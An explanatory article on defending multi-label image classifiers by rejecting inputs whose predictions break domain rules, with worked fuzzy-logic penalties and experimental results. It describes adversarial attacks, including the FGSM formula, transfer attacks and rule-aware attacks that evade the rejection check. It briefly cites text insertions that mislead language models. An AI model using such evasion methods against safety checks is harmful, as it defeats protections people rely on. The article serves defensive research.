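# Rejecting adversarial inputs by checking a classifier's outputs against domain knowledge

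## Adversarial inputs, multi-label predictions and the option to refuse

Knowledge-based rejection is a way to protect a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, against people who tamper with those inputs. It suits classifiers that predict several classes at once, because their predictions can contradict each other. For example, a classifier may predict that a photograph shows a cat but not an animal. One of those predictions must be wrong, whatever the photograph shows. The system holds a list of facts, such as that every cat is an animal, measures how far each prediction conflicts with them, and refuses the input when the conflict is too large. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) developed the idea and tested it on three collections of images in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*.

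### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The earliest work, from 2004 onwards, concerned spam filters. A few well-chosen changes to an email's text could get it past a simple filter, as Sotgiu, one of Melacci's co-authors, recounts in the doctoral thesis *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2023). The subject became widely known about ten years later, when Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks that classified images very well.

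Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the usual illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda and added faint noise calculated for that photograph and for the image network GoogLeNet. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but the network's answer changed from "panda", with 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence, according to a caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview of the technique for radiologists. Confidence here means only the score the network attaches to its answer.

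The calculation is short:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

Here x is the image, a long list of pixel values, and J(x) is the network's error on it. The gradient ∇J(x) gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the error. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, ε. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

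Goodfellow and colleagues explain why tiny changes to an input are enough to change a network's output. Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, then moving every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the sum by ε × m × n. With 100,000 pixel values and an average weight of 0.1, changing each value by 0.007, which is too little to see, shifts the sum by 70.

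The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change to the input that an attack may make. The size of a change is measured with a norm, which combines the changes to all the pixel values into one number. The max norm is the largest single change, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker moves 10,000 pixel values by 0.007 each, the change measures 0.007 in the max norm and 0.7 in the L2 norm. Goodfellow and colleagues used the max norm and Melacci and colleagues used the L2 norm, so their values of ε are not directly comparable. Under any norm, a larger budget makes a wrong answer more likely and the tampering easier for a person to notice.

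### One label or several

GoogLeNet picks one class from a list. Its last step, softmax, computes e^z for each class's raw score z and divides it by the sum of e^z over all classes. The results always sum to one, so a higher result for "gibbon" means a lower combined result for the other classes. Some class always has the highest result.

A multi-label classifier gives each class its own score, so that an input can have several labels or none. The usual function for this is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes a raw score into the range from 0 to 1 without regard to the other classes. The classifier then assigns every class whose score passes a fixed mark, 0.5 in the experiments of Melacci and colleagues. Invented raw scores for two photographs show the difference (softmax values may not sum exactly to one because of rounding):

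| Class | Photograph A: raw score | Sigmoid | Softmax | Photograph B: raw score | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Animal | −1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Motorbike | −3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Vehicle | −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Sigmoid outputs label photograph A as a cat but not an animal, which is a contradiction, and give photograph B none of the four labels. Softmax hides both results. It makes "cat" and "animal" compete, although a cat is both, and it gives "cat" a score of 0.61 for photograph B only because the other classes scored even lower.

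Sigmoid outputs don't have to be consistent with each other, so a classifier can give "cat" a high score and "animal" a low one. If the two scores agree on ordinary photographs, it is because the classifier learned this from examples or from rules that its designers added to the training. The agreement can break down on inputs unlike the training photographs, and knowledge-based rejection uses such disagreements to decide which inputs to refuse.

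### Refusing an input, and the two ways to get it wrong

Many defences aim to classify tampered inputs correctly. The best known is adversarial training, in which designers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier their correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a network that reads handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But generating attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation, and the protection tends to cover only the kinds of attack the designers thought of. Mumuni and Mumuni (2024) stress this second limit in their survey, *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*. They also object that such defences learn from data alone and cannot detect an illogical prediction.

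A system can instead decline to answer. This is a more modest aim, because the system only has to notice that something is wrong, not recover the true label. The system can make two kinds of error. It may refuse a legitimate input, and the share of legitimate inputs it refuses is called the false rejection rate. Or it may accept an altered input and give the wrong answer. Almost every method of refusal computes a suspicion score and compares it with a threshold. A stricter threshold lets through fewer altered inputs but refuses more legitimate ones. Melacci and colleagues accepted a false rejection rate of 10% on the legitimate images they used to set their threshold.

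The simplest way to judge whether an input is suspicious is by the classifier's own confidence. Confidence-based rejection refuses an input when the highest class score falls below a cut-off. *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard baseline for detecting misclassified inputs and credits it to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017). The method uses scores the classifier already computes and needs no knowledge of the attack.

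Refusing low-confidence predictions works when wrong answers get low scores, and attackers can often avoid that. In the panda example, the altered picture got a higher score as a gibbon (99.3%) than the original got as a panda (57.7%), so any cut-off strict enough to refuse the false gibbon would also refuse the real panda. The digit-reading network of Goodfellow and colleagues had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers before adversarial training, and 81.4% in the errors that remained afterwards.

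Part of the reason is that training only penalises mistakes on the training examples. Sotgiu points out that a classifier can assign a region with hardly any examples to almost any class without affecting its training error. Its scores don't have to drop there either. Melacci and colleagues, citing 2019 work by Hein and others, note that networks with ReLU units (a very common building block that passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero) typically give high-confidence predictions far from the training data. Such a network divides the input space into regions and applies one linear function in each. Far enough out in any one direction, the input stays in a single region, where the gap between two raw scores usually keeps growing with distance, and softmax turns a large gap into a score close to one.

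Confidence may also carry real information about whether an input is adversarial but still be a poor basis for rejecting it. Yao and colleagues studied attacks that insert text to mislead language models that sort news articles by topic. Manipulated answers usually had lower confidence than unmanipulated ones, yet a cut-off that allowed at most 5% false alarms missed 51–70% of one kind of attack on three of the models. More elaborate methods, including neural rejection, use scores that fall as an input moves away from the training data.

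### Refusing a contradiction

Knowledge-based rejection puts a different score of suspicion in the place of confidence. Melacci and colleagues explain it with a toy classifier that knows four classes: cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle. Four statements should hold for every legitimate picture:

- Every cat is an animal.
- Every motorbike is a vehicle.
- No vehicle is an animal.
- Every picture shows at least one of the four.

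Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a motorbike until the classifier labels it "cat". If the score for "animal" has not risen as well, the prediction breaks the rule that every cat is an animal, and the system refuses it. Another attacker only wants a picture of an animal to go unrecognised and lowers the score for "animal". The picture may then have no label at all, which breaks the rule that every picture shows something. In a third attack, the classifier wrongly labels a picture "cat" and also labels it "vehicle". This prediction is inconsistent with or without the label "animal", because every cat is an animal and no vehicle is.

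The check against the rules can reject an input however high the score for "cat" is. For example, scores of 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "animal" easily pass a confidence check but break the rules. The system also doesn't need earlier examples of attacks, because the rules describe cats and motorbikes rather than the ways a picture can be altered.

The toy example also shows where the check stops working. If an attacker alters the motorbike image so that the classifier labels it a cat and an animal, and neither a motorbike nor a vehicle, the labels are wrong but consistent with the rules, so the check does not reject the image. The attacker has to move four scores in the right directions within the same budget, whereas fooling an undefended classifier might take only one or two. The protection therefore depends on how much harder the rules make the attack, which varies with the rules, the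 classifier and what the attacker knows.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers describe attackers by what they know because, as Sotgiu notes, many defences did well in their authors' own tests and then failed against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model. Knowing the network's weights, the attacker can calculate the gradient exactly, take a small step that increases the error, trim the total change back to the budget if it is too large, and repeat.

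In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker cannot access the target model's internals and does not know about the defence. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, computes an adversarial input against the substitute, and gives that input to the target. This often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples on their adversarially trained digit classifier and tested them on the ordinary one, which misclassified 40.9% of them.

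Authors use the term "black-box" differently. In the black-box experiments of Melacci and colleagues, the attacker knows the target network's architecture but not its learned weights. Sotgiu's thesis classes attackers with this kind of partial knowledge as grey-box. The black-box figures of Melacci and colleagues are therefore for an attacker who knows more than the term suggests.

An attacker with full access to the network's weights may still ignore the rules, in which case the classifier's labels for the altered inputs can easily contradict them. A rule-aware attack is a white-box attack in which the attacker also tries to keep the conflict with the rules below the threshold for refusal. Melacci and colleagues built such an attack against their own defence and found that it can get through, though it needs a larger change to the input. They argue that in many practical settings the attacker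 is unlikely to have the rules, but they leave open how hard it would be to infer them. That argument seems stronger for specialised rules, such as those about the parts of an industrial machine, than for the fact that cats are animals, which any attacker could guess. *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) presents a method for making multi-label classifiers give wrong labels that are consistent with one another, and the method scales to thousands of labels.

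### Where the method came from

The rules were first used in machine learning to make up for missing labels, because labelled examples are expensive. Marco Gori, Stefano Melacci and others at the University of Siena did this with logical statements, in a line of research called learning from constraints. For example, even if nobody has labelled a photograph, a designer can require that the classifier never call it a cat without also calling it an animal. The researchers converted each statement into a formula that measures how far a prediction breaks it, and training then reduced that number along with the ordinary errors. By 2013 Gori and Melacci were also using constraints to check a classifier's outputs.

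Battista Biggio, Fabio Roli and their colleagues at the University of Cagliari came from research on attacks. In 2013, Biggio and others had shown that attackers could use gradients to fool neural networks. The two groups, together with Gabriele Ciravegna of the University of Florence, used the constraints to detect adversarial examples. They scored how suspicious a new input was with the same number that training had reduced on ordinary data. *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2020), the first version of their paper, appeared on 6 June 2020. The final version, dated 29 December 2021, rephrased the title as a statement, and a journal of the engineering society IEEE printed it in 2022.

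## Writing class relationships as rules and scoring violations

The system uses the classifier's scores to compute a penalty for each rule, ranging from 0 when the prediction fully obeys the rule to 1 when it breaks the rule as badly as possible. It then multiplies each penalty by a weight and adds the results to get the input's violation score, which Melacci and colleagues call the constraint loss.

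Many rules need classes that the user never asked for. Someone who wants to tell zebras from tigers may not care whether a classifier recognises hoofs, but a rule about hoofs only works if the classifier gives "hoofs" a score. The classes the user wants are the main classes. The classes that the classifier predicts only so that the system can check the rules are the auxiliary classes. The three image collections of Melacci and colleagues have the following classes and rules:

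| Collection | Main classes | Auxiliary classes | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 7 species | 26 traits and broader groups, such as "hoofs" and "mammal" | 16 if-then rules; exactly one species; at least one trait or group |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 kinds of thing, from roses to rockets | 20 groups of five | 120 if-then rules; exactly one kind; exactly one group |
| PASCAL-Part | 20 kinds of object | 44 parts of objects | 44 rules from a part to its possible objects; 16 from an object to its parts; at least one object |

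### The kinds of rule

The simplest kind of relationship is inclusion, where everything in one class also belongs to another. CIFAR-100 has a hundred such rules, one for each main class, like "every beaver is an aquatic mammal". Each has the form "if A, then B", where A is the premise and B is the conclusion.

A premise can have several conditions. The rules for ANIMALS come from a benchmark by Patrick Winston and include "if it flies and lays eggs, it is a bird" and "if it is a carnivore, tawny and has dark spots, it is a cheetah". These rules hold for this collection because it contains only seven species. They don't hold in general, since many insects fly and lay eggs, and leopards are tawny carnivores with dark spots. Similarly, the CIFAR-100 rule that every aquatic mammal is a beaver, dolphin, otter, seal or whale holds for its dataset but not in general. If a user submits a photograph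 of a manatee and the classifier correctly labels it only as an aquatic mammal, the prediction breaks the rule. A designer therefore has to know which inputs the system will receive as well as which facts are true.

Exclusion rules concern classes that cannot occur together, such as "vehicle" and "animal" in the toy example. These rules can also come from physical facts. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained a multi-label classifier to recognise which faces of a die are visible in a picture. Opposite faces exclude each other because nobody can see both at once.

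Rules about wholes and parts usually come in pairs. In PASCAL-Part, a handlebar implies a bicycle or a motorbike, and a motorbike implies a wheel, a headlight, a handlebar or a saddle. The second rule uses "or" because a photograph may show only part of the motorbike. With "and", the rule would be false for every picture of a motorbike in which something hides the saddle.

The last two kinds of rule apply to a list of classes. "At least one" rules out a prediction with no label from the list, and "exactly one" also rules out a prediction with more than one. ANIMALS and CIFAR-100 have "exactly one" rules for their main classes, because each image shows one main class. A PASCAL-Part photograph can show a person on a horse, so its main classes have only an "at least one" rule.

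### From a rule to a penalty

In ordinary logic a statement is either true or false, but a classifier's scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic treats each score as a degree of truth. Functions called t-norms (short for triangular norms) calculate the truth of "A and B" from the truth of A and the truth of B. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) lists the requirements for a t-norm. The order and grouping of the inputs must not affect the result, raising an input must never lower the result, and combining any value with full truth must leave that value unchanged.

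Melacci and colleagues use the product t-norm, which multiplies truth values. If A and B are the scores of two classes, the truth value of "A and B" is AB, and the truth value of "not A" is 1 − A. The other formulas follow from these two.

"A implies B" is false in only one case, when A is true and B is not. The truth of "A and not B" is A(1 − B), so the truth of the implication is 1 − A(1 − B). The penalty is the distance from full truth:

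penalty for "A implies B" = A(1 − B)

"A excludes B" means "A implies not B", so its score comes from replacing B with 1 − B in the implication formula A(1 − B). This gives A(1 − (1 − B)), which is AB. Swapping A and B doesn't change the result, so the designer can write either "no vehicle is an animal" or "no animal is a vehicle".

An "at least one" rule is violated only if every class on its list is absent. Its penalty is therefore the truth value of "not A and not B and not C ...", which is the product of (1 − score) over the listed classes.

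Longer rules combine these steps:

| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A implies B | A(1 − B) | Every beaver is an aquatic mammal |
| A and B imply C | AB(1 − C) | What flies and lays eggs is a bird |
| A implies B or C | A(1 − B)(1 − C) | A handlebar belongs to a bicycle or a motorbike |
| A implies B and C | A(1 − BC) | A motorbike shows both a wheel and a saddle |
| A excludes B | AB | No vehicle is an animal |
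| At least one of A, B, C | (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − C) | Every picture shows something on the list |

Suppose we draw each label independently at random, with its score as its probability. The penalty for each rule in the table is then the probability that the drawn labels break that rule.

A rule's wording can greatly affect the penalty. For example, a picture might score 0.95 for "motorbike", 0.9 for "wheel" and 0.1 each for "headlight", "handlebar" and "saddle". If the rule requires a motorbike to have at least one of these four parts, the penalty is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.07. If it requires all four, the penalty is about 0.95. Melacci and colleagues expect rules with "and" in the conclusion to be more useful for rejection because they are harder to satisfy, though they say this depends on what the classifier has learned.

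Rules that contain long lists joined by "or" are especially weak. The PASCAL-Part rule for "person" lists 13 parts. If the classifier scores each part at 0.2, well below the 0.5 threshold for assigning a label, the penalty is at most 0.8¹³, or about 0.05. The rule for "TV monitor" lists only the screen, so if the screen scores 0.2, the penalty can reach 0.8.

A single wrong connective can also make a rule heavily penalize correct outputs. In the August 2020 version of the paper by Melacci and colleagues, one ANIMALS rule is "hair or mammal", probably a misprint of the final version's "hair implies mammal". For an ostrich with scores of 0.02 for "hair" and 0.03 for "mammal", the penalty is about 0.95 with "or" and 0.02 with "implies".

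### Scoring four predictions

The violation score is the weighted sum of the penalties:

violation score = μ₁ × penalty₁ + μ₂ × penalty₂ + … + μₗ × penaltyₗ

Here l is the number of rules and each μ is the weight of one rule. The score lies between 0 and the sum of the weights. If every weight is 1, the score is the number of rules that the random labels described above would break on average.

An invented example with the four toy rules shows what the score detects. The outputs are in the order cat, animal, motorbike, vehicle, and every weight is 1.

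| Prediction | Outputs | Cat implies animal | Motorbike implies vehicle | Vehicle excludes animal | At least one | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean motorbike | 0.02, 0.03, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.078 |
| Contradictory fake cat | 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.810 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.975 |
| Coherent fake cat | 0.95, 0.97, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.078 |
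| Hesitant motorbike | 0.30, 0.30, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0.078 | 0.708 |

The contradictory fake cat scores more than twelve times as high as the clean motorbike, and most of its score comes from one rule.

The coherent fake cat has the same violation score as the clean motorbike, so no threshold can reject one and accept the other. Weighting the two inclusion rules unequally would separate the scores only slightly, and a threshold between them would also reject genuine cats.

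The hesitant motorbike is harder to judge. Thresholding its outputs at 0.5 gives the labels "motorbike" and "vehicle", which are correct and break no rule. But its violation score is 0.708, much closer to the contradictory fake cat's score than to the clean motorbike's. This is because the penalty A(1 − B) is zero only when A is 0 or B is 1. If A and B are equal, the penalty is A(1 − A), which peaks at 0.25 when both scores are 0.5. An uncertain classifier therefore gets a moderate penalty from nearly every rule, and the penalties add up.

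### Whether hesitation counts as a violation

The result for the hesitant motorbike depends on the choice of t-norm. The Łukasiewicz t-norm, named after the Polish logician, gives "A and B" the value A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The same derivation as before leads to these penalties:

- "A implies B" costs A − B, or 0 if B is at least as high as A.
- "A excludes B" costs A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative.
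- "At least one" costs 1 minus the sum of the scores, or 0 if that is negative.

The Gödel t-norm takes the smaller of the two values. Its penalty for "A implies B" is the smaller of A and 1 − B, its penalty for "A excludes B" is the smaller of A and B, and its penalty for "at least one" is the smallest of the values (1 − score). The four predictions then have these violation scores:

| Prediction | Product | Łukasiewicz | Gödel |
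|---|---|---|---|
| Clean motorbike | 0.078 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Contradictory fake cat | 0.975 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Coherent fake cat | 0.078 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Hesitant motorbike | 0.708 | 0 | 1.40 |

The choice of t-norm determines whether hesitation counts as a violation. With the Łukasiewicz t-norm, hesitation adds no penalty here because the scores for "motorbike" and "vehicle" are equal, which fully satisfies the inclusion rule. With the Gödel t-norm, the hesitant motorbike scores higher than the contradictory fake cat, so any threshold that rejects the fake cat also rejects the motorbike. With the product t-norm, a threshold between 0.708 and 0.975 would separate them.

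The choice of t-norm does not fully determine a rule's score, because "implies" has more than one definition. Melacci and colleagues treat "A implies B" as "not both A and not B". *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) notes that logicians traditionally define fuzzy logics through residuated lattices, which derive "implies" from "and" in a different way. For the product t-norm, the traditional definition makes "A implies B" fully true when B is at least as high as A, and gives it the value B/A otherwise. If the three if-then rules use this definition, the hesitant motorbike's violation score falls from 0.708 to 0.078, and the remaining 0.078 comes entirely from the "at least one" rule. The contradiction between "cat" and "animal" still scores 0.89.

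Which behaviour is better depends on which inputs the designer wants to reject. An attacker limited to small perturbations may only be able to push the outputs into the middle range, and a score that rises when the classifier is uncertain can catch such inputs. But the classifier may also be uncertain about a legitimate photograph that is dark or blurred. With the product t-norm, the violation score measures both contradiction and low confidence, so a high score does not prove that the labels conflict. Melacci and colleagues used the product t-norm throughout and say that future work could improve how they converted rules into formulas.

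Most research on this choice concerns training. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that the Łukasiewicz penalty provides no training signal once the conclusion scores at least as high as the premise. If a classifier gives 0.499 to "raven" and 0.5 to "black", both predictions are uncertain, but the rule that ravens are black produces no penalty. They found that many well-known fuzzy operators were unsuitable for training, and that the combinations with the best results broke some of the usual laws of logic.

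No choice is ideal, because no function of two real numbers can combine three properties one might want of "and", according to a 2020 theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that Flinkow and colleagues cite. "A and A" should have the same value as A, the grouping of a long chain should not matter, and the result should rise smoothly whenever either input rises. The product lacks the first property, since "0.6 and 0.6" has the value 0.36, and the Gödel minimum lacks the third, because it ignores changes to the larger input.

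Flinkow and colleagues propose a new logic that replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes and shoes, with a rule against confusing clothing with footwear. They then used a formal verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget can break a rule. It confirmed the rule for 97.4% of test inputs when the network was trained with their logic, and for 31.0% when it was trained with DL2, a 2019 method designed for machine learning. These results don't show which formula is best for rejection, because a network that never breaks a rule near its training data may be reliable, but checking for violations can't flag any of its wrong predictions there.

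### Implications with a false premise

An implication can be violated only when its premise is true. "Every cat is an animal" holds for a photograph of a teapot because the teapot is not a cat. The penalty A(1 − B) is likewise 0 whenever A is 0, whatever the value of B.

An attacker can get around a rule because a prediction that breaks it can be repaired in more than one way. Van Krieken and colleagues describe two obvious repairs for a prediction that breaks "all ravens are black". Deciding that the bird was black satisfies the rule, and so does deciding that it was not a raven. Similarly, a penalty of 0.81 for a cat that is not an animal disappears if the score for "animal" rises to 1 or the score for "cat" falls to 0. A rejection system doesn't need to identify which label is wrong, but an attacker who wants to remove the penalty can change whichever score is easier to move.

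Rules with several conditions are easier to evade, because lowering the score for any one condition is enough. The 16 if-then rules for ANIMALS infer broader groups or species from traits, and none has a species in its premise, so a false "zebra" label does not by itself violate any of them. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cheetah until the classifier labels it a zebra. The attack can still be detected if the cheetah's traits keep their high scores. If "carnivore" scores 0.95, "tawny" and "dark spots" score 0.9 each, and "cheetah" has dropped to 0.05, the rule that a tawny carnivore with dark spots is a cheetah has a penalty of 0.73. If the attack also lowers "dark spots" to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.08.

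In the extreme case, where every output is 0, all the if-then rules hold because their premises are false, and all the exclusion rules hold too. The same is nearly true when the outputs are merely low. If all four classes in the toy example score 0.05, the two inclusion rules and the exclusion rule give a total penalty of 0.10, about the same as for the clean motorbike. Only the "at least one" rule penalizes such a prediction heavily, with a penalty of 0.81.

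### Choosing the weights

A designer who knows how certain each rule is can set the weights accordingly. Otherwise, Melacci and colleagues suggest starting with equal weights and then, as a rule of thumb, giving more weight to rules that require some class to have a high score. This offsets the fact that low scores easily satisfy the if-then rules.

In their experiments, Melacci and colleagues gave a weight of 10 to the "exactly one" rule for the main classes or, where there was none, to the "at least one" rule. All the other rules had a weight of 1. They did this to make the classifier take decisions, specifically on the unlabelled training images, according to the August 2020 version. An unlabelled image has no correct answer to check against, so a network could satisfy every if-then rule on it by predicting no class at all. The larger weight heavily penalizes this. They used the same weights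 to score new inputs, although their method allows different weights for training and scoring.

The weight has a large effect on the scores. In ANIMALS, the "exactly one" rule accounts for 10 of the highest possible violation score of 27. In the toy example, a weight of 10 on the "at least one" rule raises the score of the prediction with four outputs of 0.05 from 0.91 to 8.24. It also doubles the score of the hesitant motorbike, from 0.71 to 1.41, but raises the score of the contradictory fake cat only from 0.97 to 1.56. So a weight meant to prevent empty predictions also makes hesitation harder to distinguish from contradiction.

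### Two ways to write "exactly one"

A single formula can express an "exactly one" rule by listing every permitted case. For three species, the formula is "a cheetah and neither of the others, or a tiger and neither of the others, or a zebra and neither of the others". With the product t-norm, the truth of each case is the score of its class multiplied by (1 − score) for every other class. The penalty is the product of (1 − truth) over all cases.

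The alternative is to split the rule into several parts. One part requires at least one of the classes to be present. Each of the others takes one class and requires that, if it is present, none of the rest are. The penalty for each of these is that class's score multiplied by 1 minus the product of (1 − score) over the other classes.

Suppose the scores are 0.9 for "cheetah", 0.8 for "tiger" and 0 for "zebra". The single formula gives truth values of 0.18 for "cheetah only", 0.08 for "tiger only" and 0 for "zebra only", so the penalty is 0.82 × 0.92 × 1, or 0.75. In the split version, "at least one" adds 0.02, and the parts for "cheetah" and "tiger" add 0.72 each. The total is 1.46, because the conflict between cheetah and tiger appears in both of their parts. Switching versions therefore changes the scale of the violation score even if the weights stay the same.

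Melacci and colleagues used the single formula for the 7 species in the ANIMALS dataset. For CIFAR-100, they had trouble balancing that formula against the ordinary training error. They found it easier to tune the version split into parts, because training can violate some parts while satisfying the rest.

Splitting the formula by class may also help training when there are many classes. If an undecided network gives every class a score of 0.5, the single formula has a penalty of about 0.95 with 7 classes. With 100 classes, each permitted case has a truth of 0.5 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is practically zero. The penalty is then almost exactly 1, and a small change to any one score leaves it there, so it provides no useful guidance for training. In the split version, the part for each class has a penalty of about 0.5, which shrinks as that class's score falls.

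### Computing cost

The program converts the rules into formulas once, before training. To check an input, the system runs the network once, regardless of the number of rules, and puts the scores into the formulas. According to Melacci and colleagues, the computation needed to evaluate the formulas grows almost in proportion to the number of rules, though rules that mention more classes produce longer formulas. The training program repeats this evaluation each time it updates the network, and an attacker who wants to take the rules into account repeats it each time they change the input.

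CIFAR-100 has the largest set of penalties. If both of its "exactly one" rules take the split form, they contribute 101 and 21 penalties, which with the 120 if-then rules makes 242. The longest formulas multiply about a hundred numbers, so calculating the whole violation score directly takes somewhat over 10,000 multiplications, compared with the billions a large image network typically needs to process a single photograph.

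The auxiliary classes usually add the most work, because someone has to collect labels for them and the network has to learn them even if the user wants only the main classes. For much larger rule sets, Melacci and colleagues suggest limiting the number of rules that mention any one class, or using a random selection of rules at each training step. They needed neither measure in their own experiments.

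## Training the classifier so that violations carry information

A designer can add the rule check to a finished classifier if it already predicts every class in the rules. The designer can also include the violation score in the training error, so that the classifier learns to obey the rules on ordinary images. Melacci and colleagues tested both options.

The check works only if the violation score is low for ordinary images and clearly higher for altered ones. Training with the rules lowers the score for ordinary images but may also lower it for altered ones.

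### The training objective

Training looks for the network weights that make this sum as small as possible:

supervised loss + λ × average violation score

The supervised loss measures how far the outputs are from the known labels. The average violation score covers all the training images, including those without labels, because it depends only on the outputs. The number λ sets how much a broken rule counts compared with a wrong label. If λ is 0, the rules don't affect training.

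Training treats the rules as soft constraints. It penalises violations but does not forbid them, so the average violation score need not reach zero. This approach was common by 2017. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) cites seven works from 2015 to 2017 that applied logical constraints to network outputs, and describes the usual method as replacing logical operators with t-norms.

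Suppose an unlabelled photograph scores 0.9 for "cat" and 0.3 for "animal". The penalty for "every cat is an animal" is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. Raising the score for "animal" and lowering the score for "cat" would both reduce it. To find out which change training favours, we can calculate how fast the penalty changes with each raw score:

- for "cat", 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.063
- for "animal", 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189

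If training could adjust the two raw scores separately, a small step would raise "animal" three times as much as it lowered "cat". If the photograph shows a cat, the network learns something about animals from an unlabelled image. But if it shows a furry cushion, the same step raises the cushion's "animal" score, which makes the network's mistake more consistent with the rule that cats are animals.

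Melacci and colleagues argue that rules add useful information to training only when labels are missing. If every picture of a cat already has the label "animal", the rule that cats are animals just repeats the labels. When labels are scarce, rules can replace them with little effort, because an expert writes a rule once and it applies to every image.

Other work suggests that rules can also help when no labels are missing. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) reports that a related rule-based loss made predictions more accurate and more likely to satisfy the constraints in tests on four tasks, with partly and fully labelled data. A full set of labels may imply a rule without containing enough examples for the network to learn it reliably. Melacci and colleagues left most of the training images unlabelled in all three collections, so their experiments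 can't show whether rules help with full labels.

### The data and the networks

Melacci and colleagues removed labels on purpose to imitate a project that cannot afford to label everything. Only 30% of the training images had any labels. In two of the collections, even those images had only some of their labels:

| Collection | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Labels missing from each labelled training image | Share of all training labels known |
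|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 5,808 | 1,244 | 1,243 | 90% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% | 30% |
| PASCAL-Part | 7,072 | 1,515 | 1,515 | 70% | 9% |

A label here is a yes or no for one class. With 33 classes and 3% of the labels known, ANIMALS averaged about one known label per training image. The researchers removed the same percentage of "yes" and "no" labels. For tuning, they used the validation images, all of which had at least some labels.

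All the classifiers started from ResNet50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the transfer learning (TL) version, the researchers left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a new last layer, with one sigmoid output per class. In the fine-tuning (FT) version, they also adjusted the last convolutional layer, which computes some of the image features that the last layer uses. FT can therefore change these features to fit the labels and rules.

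To choose λ, the researchers tried eight values from 0.01 to 100 with three-fold cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, trained on two, tested on the third, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They kept the value that gave the best classification performance. The resulting models have the suffix +C.

They also trained a version of TL with a larger λ, marked +CC, which gave up some accuracy for more consistent outputs. They didn't do this for FT because FT+C already had low violation scores.

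This procedure chooses λ for its effect on legitimate images. It does not measure how well the violation score separates legitimate images from altered ones, so the chosen λ may not be the best for rejection.

### What training changed on ordinary images

The table gives results on unaltered test images. For each class, the F1 score combines the percentage of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the percentage of the class's images that the classifier finds. The figure for all classes is the average of these scores. For the main classes, the table gives accuracy on ANIMALS and CIFAR-100, and F1 on PASCAL-Part, where an image can have several main classes.

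| Collection | Model | λ | Violation score | F1, all classes (%) | Main classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | TL | 0 | 0.58 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| | TL+C | 0.01 | 0.21 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| | TL+CC | 1 | 0.20 | 98.1 | 99.2 |
| | FT | 0 | 0.38 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| | FT+C | 0.01 | 0.09 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | TL | 0 | 1.44 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| | TL+C | 3 | 1.04 | 55.1 | 55.6 |
| | TL+CC | 10 | 0.73 | 53.1 | 52.8 |
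| | FT | 0 | 0.96 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| | FT+C | 3 | 0.44 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| PASCAL-Part | TL | 0 | 2.73 | 69.5 | 73.8 |
| | TL+C | 0.1 | 1.74 | 70.0 | 75.9 |
| | TL+CC | 1 | 0.74 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| | FT | 0 | 2.45 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| | FT+C | 0.1 | 0.84 | 71.0 | 75.0 |

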